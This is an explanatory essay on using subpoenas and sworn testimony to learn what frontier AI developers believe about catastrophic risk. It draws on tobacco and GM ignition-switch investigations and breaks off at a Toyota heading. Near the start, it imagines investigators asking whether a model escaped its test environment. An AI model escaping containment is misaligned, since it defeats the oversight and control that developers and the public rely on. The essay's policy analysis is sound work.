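# Can Sworn Testimony Reveal What Frontier AI Developers Believe About Risk?

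## What can a public body make a company disclose?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their staff test those models before release, and some of what they write to one another concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death, comparable damage, or loss of human control over AI systems. Outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to publish, but legislatures, courts and official inquiries can make people testify under oath, with criminal penalties for deliberate lying, and can make companies hand over their files.

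These powers might show what frontier developers believe about the risk, or they might mostly produce careful denials. The outcome depends partly on what an investigator is looking for and partly on what the law lets the investigator demand. Much of the evidence comes from other industries, including tobacco, cars, oil and aircraft, where investigators have used such powers to question executives and examine company files.

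### Four things an investigator may want

Past events are the simplest thing to ask about. An investigator can ask whether a model got out of its test environment in a given month, who knew, and whether the company delayed the release. Events leave traces in logs, emails and other people's memories, so the investigator can compare a witness's account with independent evidence.

An investigator who has an internal analysis, such as a test report or a memo on what might go wrong, does not need to rely on anyone's memory of what it said. The difficulty is knowing that the document exists and wording the request to cover it.

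A numerical estimate, such as a 2 per cent chance of a certain kind of accident within five years, can be checked only if somebody wrote it down. Even then, the document proves only that the figure existed, not that it was sound or that management accepted it. If nobody made the calculation, a demand for documents will not produce one, because the company has to hand over only records that already exist. A witness can still give a number when asked, but may have come up with it shortly before answering.

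A person's own belief is the hardest thing to obtain. No file contains it, so an investigator can only infer it from what the person told colleagues, what precautions they argued for, or what they did with money. If an executive testifies that the danger seems small to them, the claim is very difficult to disprove without a private message that contradicts it. The question of what a company believes may also have no single answer, because several hundred employees may hold several hundred views.

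### A congressional inquiry, step by step

A US congressional inquiry usually begins with a letter from a committee asking a company for documents or a briefing. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress, calls informal and voluntary exchanges the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. These exchanges are quick, but the company chooses which papers to provide and how to word its answers. The Supreme Court observed in 1927 that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete" and that Congress therefore needs some way to compel disclosure.

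An executive may voluntarily testify at a hearing, where committee members question witnesses, usually in public. An employee may instead agree to a "transcribed interview", which is private questioning with a full transcript. According to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients under investigation, many witnesses who give non-public testimony do so in this form. Many committees let the chair decide whether to require an oath, and most statements to committees are unsworn, although a deliberate falsehood can be a crime with or without an oath.

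If requests fail, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority party normally controls this power. House rules require a committee vote but let the committee delegate the power to its chair, and most committees have done so. According to Covington, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee can issue a subpoena without a vote or the senior minority member's consent, but must give notice and, where practicable, consult 72 hours ahead. The House Armed Services Committee requires a majority vote. In the Senate, the Congressional Research Service found that only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can act without the senior minority member's consent. The House minority can call its own witnesses for one day of hearings, but the majority schedules that day, according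 to another Congressional Research Service report (2025). The minority has no comparable way to make an AI company hand over its files.

The recipient of a congressional subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance. It has to refuse to comply, then raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. Breadth alone is a weak objection. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a demand for all of an organisation's records, correspondence and memoranda on a stated subject, because the committee could hardly have known which papers the organisation kept. In the document production that follows, the company's lawyers search its emails, memos and test results for the requested material and deliver it, often in batches and after bargaining over dates and search terms.

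Once committee staff have the documents, they can depose the people who wrote them, which means questioning them under oath outside the hearing room with a full transcript. The House Rules Committee's *Regulations for the Use of Deposition Authority* let committee lawyers ask questions in rounds of up to 60 minutes for each party. The regulations don't limit the number of rounds, and the questioning can continue from day to day. A witness may bring two personal lawyers and may refuse a question only to preserve a privilege, a legal ground for withholding information. The chair rules on the refusal. The Congressional Research Service suggests that witnesses may answer more candidly in private than in a public hearing. That seems plausible, though it might depend on who else is in the room. Covington notes that the House education committee also admits the employer's lawyer when the questions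 concern the witness's work.

At a public hearing, members normally get five minutes each to question a witness, alternating between the parties, and long answers use up that time. One deposition round gives one side an hour, as much as twelve members get at a hearing, without a change of questioner or subject every few minutes. For a hearing, a committee may vote to let selected members or staff question a witness for up to an hour, provided both parties get equal time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*.

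If a witness defies the subpoena, the last step is contempt. A House chair who issued the subpoena alone needs the authority of the House to enforce it. Under an 1857 criminal statute, wilful refusal can bring up to a year in prison, but the Department of Justice is responsible for prosecution, and a conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the information. The committee that investigated the January 2021 attack on the Capitol held four people in contempt over deposition subpoenas, and courts had convicted two of them by the time the Congressional Research Service (2023) described the cases.

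A civil suit is a better way to get the documents, because a judge can order the witness to comply and punish continued defiance. The Senate has a statute authorizing such suits, while the House relies on less settled authority. Each chamber can also arrest and detain a witness itself, an old power that neither seems to have used since the 1930s.

Legislators can back down before reaching any of these steps. In 1971 Frank Stanton, president of the broadcaster CBS, refused to give a House subcommittee unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the full committee voted 25 to 13 for contempt, but that the House sent the matter back to the committee after members objected to the effect on the press.

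### Limits on what Congress can ask

Congress may investigate only in support of its power to make laws. The leading case, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), arose from a Senate inquiry into the Attorney General's failure to prosecute people over the Teapot Dome scandal. The Senate wanted testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court held that the senators were really putting the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court reversed because Congress could legislate on the subject, and the Court presumed that legislation was the aim.

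In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a witness's contempt conviction because a witness must be able to see how the questions relate to the subject of the inquiry. It also said that Congress may not expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020) repeated that limit and the rule that Congress may not use subpoenas to enforce the law or to try anyone for a crime. It also set a stricter test for a president's personal papers, but that test appears to have no bearing on ordinary companies.

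These limits leave a committee broad power to investigate. If Congress could regulate frontier models, a committee can ask their developers what they know about the dangers, even if no one has drafted a bill. Judges are reluctant to examine whether the committee has a political motive for asking.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution is a more serious obstacle, at least for testimony from individuals. It lets people refuse to give testimony that might help convict them, and the Supreme Court reads it as covering innocent people who fear that ambiguous facts could incriminate them. Corporations do not have this right. The right also does not protect the contents of documents written voluntarily, although it may let people withhold their own papers if handing them over would confirm that the papers exist. A chief executive can therefore refuse to testify about a danger, but the company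 still has to hand over the email in which the executive described it.

Congress can overcome an individual's refusal to testify by granting immunity. A majority of either chamber, or two-thirds of the full committee, can seek a court order that compels the testimony. Prosecutors then may not use that testimony, or evidence they derive from it, against the witness, except in a case about false or withheld testimony. They can still prosecute the witness on other evidence.

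Companies can claim attorney-client privilege, but not the Fifth Amendment right. The privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, but not the underlying facts. In court, a valid claim normally prevents disclosure. Congressional committees have long maintained that they may accept or reject such a claim at their discretion, because judges created the privilege and the Constitution does not mention it. A passing remark in *Mazars* seems to imply that subpoena recipients keep the privilege, but the Congressional Research Service considers its meaning unclear. In practice, committees tend to give valid claims substantial weight. A risk analysis that a developer's lawyers commissioned to advise on liability could therefore be much harder to obtain than the same analysis by its engineers.

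### How other bodies compare

Congress is neither the only body with such powers nor obviously the best equipped to question a technical witness.

| Body | Who asks | For how long | On refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislature or city council | Elected members, sometimes staff | Local rules and the chair decide | Varies; often a court order, then contempt |
| US federal agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission | Agency lawyers, usually in private | Agency rules decide | The agency asks a federal court to enforce its demand |
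| Civil lawsuit in a US federal court | The opposing side's lawyers | Normally one day of seven hours per deposition | The judge can order an answer, impose penalties or treat a disputed fact as proved |
| UK inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 | Mainly the inquiry's own lawyers; also the panel and, with permission, other parties' lawyers | The chair decides | A criminal offence; the High Court can also enforce the order |
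| Australian royal commission | Mainly lawyers assisting the commission | The commission decides | A criminal offence, with prison possible |

A long hearing does not necessarily mean long questioning. Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that the New York City Council subpoenaed the developer SpaceXAI in September 2026. The Council held an AI hearing the next month that ran for just over ten hours, but BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) lists 106 speakers.

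Civil discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, suits the harder questions about risk in two ways. A party can put written questions that the other side must answer under oath, so a lawyer can define the harm and the time period exactly before asking for a probability. A party can also require a company to choose a witness to speak for it. That witness must find out what the organisation knows before testifying, so not having been personally involved is a poor reason not to answer. However, discovery requires a lawsuit to which the questions are relevant, and judges often allow companies to keep sensitive material confidential. Agencies can demand written answers without suing anyone, but only on matters within their legal remit.

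In the British and Australian inquiries, lawyers who have read the documents do most of the questioning and can question one witness for hours. A UK chair can also require a written statement before the witness appears. The two systems differ on self-incrimination. A witness before a UK inquiry may withhold whatever they could withhold in a civil court. An Australian royal commission can generally compel an answer even if it incriminates the witness, but the law then restricts the use of that answer against them in later proceedings. This removes one reason for silence, but it doesn't protect the company's share price or reputation, which an executive may also fear for. A government has to establish either type of inquiry and set its terms of reference.

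## What did the tobacco executives' sworn denials reveal?

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. The subcommittee was examining whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate nicotine as a drug. In March the head of the FDA had told the subcommittee that nicotine was addictive and that manufacturers might be controlling the dose. The executives denied both claims. Over the following years millions of pages of company documents became public, so outsiders could compare the sworn answers with what people inside the companies had written.

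### What the executives said

The executives came in response to letters from the subcommittee's chair, Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. None objected when he asked to put them under oath, according to the transcript in PBS Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. Each had about ten minutes to summarise a written statement. William Campbell of Philip Morris and James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds got five more minutes at the request of Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican.

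Most of the statements dealt with manufacturing. The executives denied spiking cigarettes with nicotine or adjusting its level to keep people smoking. Campbell also told the subcommittee that "cigarette smoking is not addictive", compared cigarettes to coffee and pointed to the 40 million Americans who had quit.

Waxman asked James Johnston whether he accepted the Surgeon General's estimate that smoking killed more than 400,000 people a year. Johnston objected that the figure came from a computer model that could count the same death several times. Waxman then asked for Johnston's own number. This was a request for an internal risk estimate, meaning an organisation's own judgement of how likely or severe a harm is. Johnston replied, "I do not know." Asked whether smoking caused heart disease, lung cancer or emphysema, he answered, "It may."

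Waxman also read out answers from two witnesses' earlier depositions. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard had testified that he did not believe smoking caused cancer. He stood by that answer and accepted that it isolated him from the entire scientific community. Campbell maintained that nobody had proved the link. When Waxman followed up with a long speech about responsibility, Campbell asked whether there was a question.

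Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, then asked each executive in turn the question that made the hearing famous: "Do you believe nicotine is not addictive?" PBS Frontline gives the replies. Campbell answered, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." James Johnston avoided the word "believe" and said that "cigarettes and nicotine clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction", since they do not intoxicate. Wyden cut him off with "We'll take that as a no". Joseph Taddeo of U.S. Tobacco said, "I don't believe that nicotine or our products are addictive." Edward Horrigan of Liggett, Tisch, Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson and Donald Johnston of American Tobacco answered with nearly the same sentence: "I believe that nicotine is not addictive."

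Wyden had used the word "believe" in his question, though lawyers may well have also recommended that the witnesses answer "I believe." The witnesses were therefore swearing to what they believed, and to prove perjury a prosecutor would have had to show both that nicotine was addictive and that the witness privately thought so. Asking what each man had read, or what his research director had told him, would have left less room for the defence that he believed his answer.

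The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the executives also reluctantly agreed at the hearing, under pressure from several subcommittee members, to hand over their animal research, notes and internal memoranda. James Johnston refused to provide material he considered a trade secret, and the subcommittee threatened him with a subpoena.

### What the companies had written down

The best-known of the company papers is a memo that Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote on 17 July 1963, more than thirty years before the executives testified. It discussed nicotine research by the Battelle Memorial Institute. *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998), a comparison of the testimony with company files by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, quotes Yeaman's view that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive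 drug".

Congress got this memo through a leak rather than a request to the company. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied about 4,000 pages while sorting the company's documents, according to Bergman and Zill's PBS Frontline investigation, *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. Some of the papers reached members of Congress. Brown & Williamson sued Williams, according to a later report by the Surgeon General. Stanton Glantz, John Slade and colleagues analysed the papers in several articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) in July 1995. They concluded that Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, had known by the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive.

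The memo is weaker evidence about Sandefur. It shows what the company's top lawyer thought in 1963, but Sandefur testified 31 years later and might never have read it. Jeffrey Wigand was better placed to know Sandefur's views, because he ran research at Brown & Williamson until it fired him in March 1993. In a deposition in November 1995, Wigand testified that Sandefur had lied to Congress about addiction. He was slightly more careful in a television interview that a senator put into the Congressional Record (1996), saying "I believe he perjured himself".

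The papers on Philip Morris's rat studies are more ambiguous. In the early 1980s, two of the company's scientists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, found that rats would press a lever to receive nicotine. Pharmacologists call a drug reinforcing if animals will work for it in this way, and they treat the result as a sign that people might come to depend on it. The company had DeNoble withdraw a paper on the results in 1983 and closed the laboratory the following year.

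Campbell denied under oath on 14 April that Philip Morris had suppressed research showing nicotine to be addictive. He pointed out that the scientist had published other papers and that government-supported research had already shown the same effect. The unpublished manuscript described nicotine as a weak reinforcer and reported no "physiological dependency" when the rats lost access to the drug. Two weeks later, DeNoble and Mele described the studies, the withdrawn paper and the closure to the same subcommittee, after Philip Morris released them from confidentiality agreements. Their account made it hard to believe that the company had treated the research as routine. But Campbell was apparently right that the manuscript did not call nicotine addictive.

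An older memo, quoted by Bergman and Zill, helps to explain why so little evidence of withdrawal came out of Philip Morris. In 1977 one of its scientists, William Dunn, told the research director that he had approved a study of nicotine withdrawal. If it found no effects, the company would want to pursue the work "with some vigor". If the results resembled those for morphine and caffeine, Dunn wrote, "we will want to bury it". The memo does not record how the study came out, but Dunn's willingness to bury such results makes the lack of withdrawal findings from the company's laboratories much less reassuring.

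The campaign group set other sworn answers beside earlier papers:

| Sworn answer, April 1994 | Earlier company record |
|---|---|
| Sandefur, Brown & Williamson: he believed nicotine was not addictive | Charles Ellis, science adviser to the parent company, 1962: "Smoking is a habit of addiction" |
| Horrigan, Liggett: he believed nicotine was not addictive | A 1976 paper on safer cigarettes asked whether to develop one if "the number of addicts will increase" |
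| James Johnston, R.J. Reynolds: "We do not survey anyone under the age of 18" | A 1976 survey of more than 11,000 teenagers aged 14 to 17 |
| Taddeo, U.S. Tobacco: customers did not "graduate" from weaker to stronger products | A 1985 company newsletter referred to "a normal graduation process" |

The group naturally chose the most damaging lines, but not all of them contradict the testimony. Johnston's answer about surveys was in the present tense, so he could have meant that the company no longer surveyed teenagers. The comparison includes no quotes on addiction from the files of Lorillard, American Tobacco or U.S. Tobacco.

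Johnston's appeal to "classic definitions" also had some basis. The Surgeon General's 1964 report had called smoking a habituation rather than an addiction, and only the 1988 report described nicotine as addictive in the way heroin and cocaine are. An executive who kept to the older definition could have meant what he said. But Yeaman and Ellis had both used the word "addiction" for smoking or nicotine in the early 1960s, in papers they did not expect the public to read.

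### The perjury inquiry

Martin Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat and former prosecutor, thought the executives might have committed crimes. His *Prosecution Memo* asked the Justice Department to investigate the companies and their executives, lawyers and public relations agents. According to Bergman and Zill, the department was unenthusiastic at first and assigned two prosecutors. By September 1996, a grand jury had subpoenaed about a dozen tobacco employees, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*. Prosecutors were by then asking whether the industry had systematically misled Congress and federal agencies. The team eventually grew to more than a dozen lawyers and about as many FBI agents.

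By 1998 the prosecutors had given up on pursuing perjury charges. Bergman and Zill attribute this to the difficulty of prosecuting anyone for a "belief". Sandefur, whom Wigand had accused of lying, had died in 1996.

The prosecutors turned to statements of fact, including what Brown & Williamson had told the FDA about a tobacco plant called Y-1. The company had developed the plant, which had twice the usual nicotine, with the biotechnology firm DNA Plant Technology. Wigand secretly told the FDA about it. Ten of the agency's investigators then visited the company's offices in Louisville and, without revealing what they knew, asked whether the company genetically engineered plants to change their nicotine content. Jack Mitchell, one of the investigators, recalled that the first answer was no. Company officials then said the company had funded some research at universities but had done none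 itself.

The FDA could recognise an incomplete answer because it was asking about a past event and already had an insider's account of it. DNA Plant Technology pleaded guilty to a minor charge and cooperated. Prosecutors warned Brown & Williamson and several of its senior executives to expect indictments.

Attorney General Janet Reno closed the criminal investigation without charges on 22 September 1999, after nearly five years, according to *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* (1999), an Associated Press report published by News On 6. Several deadlines for filing charges had passed that summer.

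### How the files became public

Lawsuits by state governments brought out far more of the industry's internal documents than the hearing had. In August 1994 Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the manufacturers, partly to recover the cost of treating smokers. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages, but the companies withheld many of the most sensitive documents under attorney-client privilege.

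The industry had involved lawyers in its research for decades. Gary Huber, whose research at Harvard the companies had funded, told Bergman and Zill that each scientist had a lawyer as a "keeper". A lawyer sat in whenever Huber briefed executives, so that the companies could claim the conversation was privileged.

Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud. H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, applied this exception to tobacco documents in 1992. In the same opinion he wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation", and an appeals court removed him from the case for bias. The Minnesota court later also applied the exception, and its rulings held. A member of the federal task force told Bergman and Zill that "Minnesota saved us a lot of time", because the state had already fought the industry's attempts to block discovery.

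Congress then helped make the disputed papers public. Republicans had won the House in November 1994, and Bliley had become chair of the full Commerce Committee. Although his Richmond district was home to a large Philip Morris plant, he subpoenaed more than 800 documents in December 1997 that the companies claimed were privileged. They became public the same week, according to PBS Frontline's timeline. A second subpoena in early 1998 covered about 39,000 more, which the Minnesota court had also ordered the companies to give up. The committee put these on the internet that April. By then a court had already largely rejected the companies' privilege claims.

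Minnesota's May 1998 settlement, for more than $6 billion, required the companies to keep a public archive of the documents in Minneapolis for ten years. The archive is probably incomplete. Wigand testified that Brown & Williamson cut damaging passages from documents and shipped other documents abroad to keep them out of reach of American subpoenas. According to the Department of Justice, a judge in a later federal case penalised Philip Morris in 2004 because eleven executives and officers had failed to preserve evidence.

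### New answers in 1998

In June 1997 the companies and the state attorneys general announced a $368.5 billion settlement that would have protected the industry from many future lawsuits. It needed approval from Congress, and Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wanted the executives to come and "admit that they now know that nicotine is addictive". The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag* observed that this would raise difficult legal issues for the industry and bring back memories of the 1994 hearing.

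Liggett had already broken with the other companies and made admissions in its own settlement with the states, but Philip Morris had not. Its chief executive testified in 1997 that if cigarettes were habit-forming, they were "much more like" Gummi Bears. A court later quoted the remark in *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, a ruling excerpted in the legal database Tobacco Control Laws.

On 29 January 1998 the heads of five companies testified to the House Commerce Committee. None of the seven men from 1994 still held his old job. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, asked, "Is nicotine addictive?" *Tobacco Execs Acknowledge Addiction*, a news report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, gives three of the answers. Laurence Tisch of Loews, which owned Lorillard, said, "It would be." His son Andrew had denied it in 1994. Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco answered yes, "under the terms that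 people use today". Vincent Gierer of U.S. Tobacco replied, "That would be accurate."

The scientific evidence had changed little in four years, but the companies now wanted Congress to pass the settlement. California Healthline's *Congress* described executives preparing to defend it and to warn that they could not accept higher costs. In February they told Congress that they would not change their marketing without substantial protection from lawsuits. Their new answers were closer to the truth, but both times the witnesses gave the answer that suited their companies. The testimony alone could not show which answer reflected what people in the industry privately believed. Congress did not pass the settlement, and the companies made a separate deal with most of the states.

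### The fraud case

On the day Reno closed the criminal investigation, the federal government sued the companies under the civil provisions of the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). The Department of Justice's *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999) accused the companies of denying that nicotine was addictive when they knew it was. The case could not send anyone to prison, but it let government lawyers question witnesses in depositions and demand more files.

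The government alleged 148 acts of fraud, and by the companies' count 27 of them concerned nicotine. Two of the alleged acts were based on the 1994 testimony. The government presented them as false denials of a factual claim, that the companies manipulated nicotine. The companies replied that the executives had only given opinions, that the First Amendment protected them, and that testimony to Congress had absolute immunity. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler rejected the immunity claim under common law and left the dispute over knowledge and intent for trial (Kessler, 2004). She wrote that a court could rarely decide fraudulent intent without a trial.

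After a nine-month trial in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Kessler (2006) found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the main findings, under a standard that defers heavily to the trial judge.

The excerpts in Tobacco Control Laws show how Judge Kessler determined what the companies knew. Scientists inside and outside the companies had studied smoking for decades, and their results were "well known, acknowledged, and accepted throughout the corporations". In a few instances, she had direct evidence about an individual. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. But Kessler mostly used circumstantial evidence to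 infer what senior executives knew. The appeals court dismissed the argument over the meaning of "addiction" because industry representatives had also denied that nicotine caused dependence.

These findings establish, to a civil standard of proof, that the companies knew nicotine was addictive and deceived the public about it. They do not show what Tisch or Taddeo personally thought when Wyden questioned them on 14 April 1994. The penalties were modest for findings of this kind. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, stop using terms such as "light", and give the public access to their documents for 15 more years. The government had requested a $10 billion programme to help people quit, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*, but she did not order it.

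### Did the hearing fail?

There is a good case that the denials revealed little. The seven executives stood by them, and no prosecutor charged any of the seven with lying. The documents that contradicted them came mainly from a paralegal, Williams, and from lawsuits, and most would probably have come out without the hearing. Williams had copied his pages before it, and Minnesota's lawyers needed the files for their case.

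The denials were still useful, because they gave critics exact words, spoken under oath by named executives, to compare with the files. Meehan used them to press for a criminal investigation, and the government cited the testimony in its fraud case. In April 1997 Wyden, by then a senator, joined health groups in calling for new hearings (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Senator Wyden and AMA Join Tobacco-Free Kids in Call for New Congressional*, 1997). The 1994 hearing also led within two weeks to testimony from DeNoble and Mele, who could describe the rat experiments first-hand.

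The hearing seems to have put the industry's position on record but failed to establish what the executives believed. Its later value depended on the release of the companies' internal files, which took a leak and years of litigation. Wyden's wording also made the answers less useful to prosecutors than direct statements of fact would have been.

The tobacco investigators could also tell that the denials were wrong before they saw any company memos, because the Surgeon General had been publishing evidence on smoking and disease for thirty years. If the head of a frontier developer swore that an AI catastrophe was unlikely, investigators would have no comparable record of past harm to check the answer against.

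## In other product scandals, did the truth come from witnesses or from files?

A leak and years of litigation, rather than questioning, brought out most of the tobacco companies' files. Three other investigations help show whether that was typical. Congress questioned Toyota in 2010 about cars that sped up on their own, General Motors (GM) in 2014 about a deadly ignition switch, and four oil companies in 2021 about climate change. In all three, executives testified under oath and internal papers came out.

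The sworn answers varied widely in accuracy. Records contradicted a GM engineer on a simple point of fact, while government engineers later supported Toyota executives' main denial. The oil executives were defending company statements mostly made before they took charge.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

GM installed the ignition switch in small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. A spring inside it was supposed to hold the key in the "run" position but was too weak, so a bump from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key to "accessory". That cut the engine, power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM specified a resistance of 20 newton-centimetres, give or take 5. At a hearing in April 2014, Representative Diana DeGette said the original switches measured between 4 and 10.

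GM's engineers had looked into complaints about the switch in 2004 and 2005. GM closed the matter, recording that "none of the solutions represents an acceptable business case", and DeGette said GM's papers put the added cost at 57 cents. GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) quotes a February 2005 notice to dealers that described the possible "stall" and asked them to have customers take unneeded items off their key chains. GM did not send the notice to customers.

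Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a side-impact crash on her 29th birthday in March 2010. The ignition of her 2005 Cobalt was in the accessory position. The day before, she had taken the car to a dealer because the engine had shut off while she was driving. Her parents sued. Mark Hood, an engineer studying the crash, bought a replacement switch for $30 and found that it differed from Melton's, although both had the same part number. GM had evidently improved the switch without changing the part number.

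In April 2013 the family's lawyers deposed Ray DeGiorgio, the switch's lead engineer. They asked whether any such change had been made without his knowledge and authorisation, and he answered, "That is correct." He added, "I was not aware of this change," according to NBC News' *Document Shows GM Engineer Approved Ignition Switch Change*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *GM engineer OKd switches below standards, papers say* (2014) reported that he also testified that GM "certainly did not approve a detent plunger design change". The plunger is the spring-loaded part that holds the key in place.

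A form dated April 2006 and signed by DeGiorgio contradicts him. It approved a redesigned switch from the supplier, Delphi. Congress had the form by the time of the April 2014 hearing, but accounts differ on who provided it. Reuters reported that GM submitted it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Document Binder Index* (2014) lists it under the numbering used for Delphi's papers rather than the numbering on most of GM's, so at least one copy probably came from Delphi. Investigators who ask a company's suppliers for the same records may still get one that the company's own search missed.

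Some GM witnesses denied things, but Gary Altman, a program engineering manager, made an admission. In a deposition in June 2013, months before GM recalled any of the cars, a lawyer asked him whether GM had "made a business decision not to fix the problem". He replied, "that's what happened, yes", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM recall*.

Mary Barra had been chief executive for less than three months when she testified to a House subcommittee on 1 April 2014. She said under oath, "I cannot tell you why it took so long" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2015). She referred many of the questions to Valukas, whose work was still under way. Glinton (2014), reporting for NPR, described her as deflecting dozens of questions "to the point of parody". When Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, showed her the 2006 form, she said she had not seen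 it before. He asked whether anyone had questioned the engineer who signed it, who still worked at GM. Barra replied that Valukas should handle the interviews without side investigations.

Barra did confirm a good deal when the questions were narrow. DeGette went through the chronology GM had given the safety regulator and asked for yes-or-no answers. Barra agreed that GM had commissioned a redesign in 2006, that the new switch had kept the old part number, and that GM had issued no recall for it until 2014. The committee already knew all this, but GM's chief executive had now accepted it on the record.

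Barra may well have been unable to answer the broader questions. She testified that she had learned of the faulty switch on 31 January 2014, and she had not read the more than 200,000 pages that GM had sent to the committee. In September, GM answered members' further questions in writing. In the covering letter to *GM's Responses to Additional Questions* (2014), it explained that several people had contributed because "no single person at GM was involved in all of the events". A chief executive is a natural choice for a hearing, but may know less about an old engineering decision than an employee several levels below.

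At a Senate hearing the next day, Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat and former prosecutor, said DeGiorgio had lied. According to Reuters, Barra said that what she had seen suggested he had, but that she wanted the internal investigation to finish first. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quoted McCaskill as blaming a "culture of cover-up" for letting an engineer lie repeatedly under oath.

Valukas published his findings in June. His law firm had collected 41 million documents and conducted about 350 interviews, and it concluded that "there is no question" that DeGiorgio knew he was approving a change (Insurance Journal, 2014). DeGiorgio told the firm's investigators that he could not remember signing the order. He also told congressional investigators that he had forgotten the decision, International Business Times reported. The form proves that his 2013 testimony was wrong, but not that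 he remembered the change when he testified, seven years after signing. Prosecutors did not charge him.

Leaving the part number unchanged also looks suspicious, because it made the improvement hard to trace, but DeGiorgio may have broken a rule without trying to hide anything. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reported that, according to Valukas, GM would very likely have finished its inquiry much sooner if others had known about the change. Delphi's chief executive later testified that carmakers had requested 120,000 engineering changes the previous year and that only 40 per cent had come with an updated part number. He called leaving the number alone "quite normal", according to WardsAuto's *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*. Barra, however, had called the practice unacceptable at GM.

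GM also had relevant information that its investigators apparently never read. A Wisconsin state trooper investigated a fatal Cobalt crash and linked the ignition to the airbag failure. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) says GM had an electronic copy of the trooper's report in its files in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014. A committee that obtained only the file might conclude that GM had understood the danger in 2007. The regulator also missed the connection, even though House committee staff found that it had enough information to identify a possible defect in 2007, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014).

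Valukas testified alongside Barra on 18 June 2014. According to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), he said that staff had regarded stalling as a matter of customer convenience until about 2009, and that he had found nobody who recognised a piece of evidence as safety information and deliberately withheld it. Tim Murphy, the subcommittee's chairman, pointed out that the Melton lawsuit had revealed the switch change. The family's investigator had taken two switches apart and compared them, which GM had not done in more than seven years of investigating the airbags.

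There were reasons to be cautious about the finding of no cover-up. GM was paying for the investigation, and the lawyers for crash victims did not respond when Valukas invited them to talk. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that the report "amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out evidence that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect.

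Federal prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion in September 2015. GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the regulator and the public from spring 2012 to about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, from the Transportation Department's inspector general. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* reported that the government said GM had understood by spring 2012 that the defect was "undeniably" a safety problem, but had concealed it and taken the matter "offline". Prosecutors could drop the charges after three years if GM met the terms of the agreement.

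Even the death count varied by source. Barra told the June hearing that the known number was "still 13". By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15, according to the Justice Department. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer running GM's compensation fund, accepted claims for 124 deaths, and Automotive Fleet gave the same figure.

GM's figure left out Brooke Melton. Barra explained in April that Melton died in a side-impact crash, and that GM had counted only frontal crashes because the switch might have disabled the airbag in those. Phil Gingrey, a Georgia Republican, objected that a stalled car without power steering or brakes could just as easily end up in the path of another vehicle. Feinberg used broader criteria and required less proof than a court would. Barra could therefore have reported GM's count honestly, even though it was a very poor guide to how many people the switch had killed.

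### Toyota and the electronic throttle

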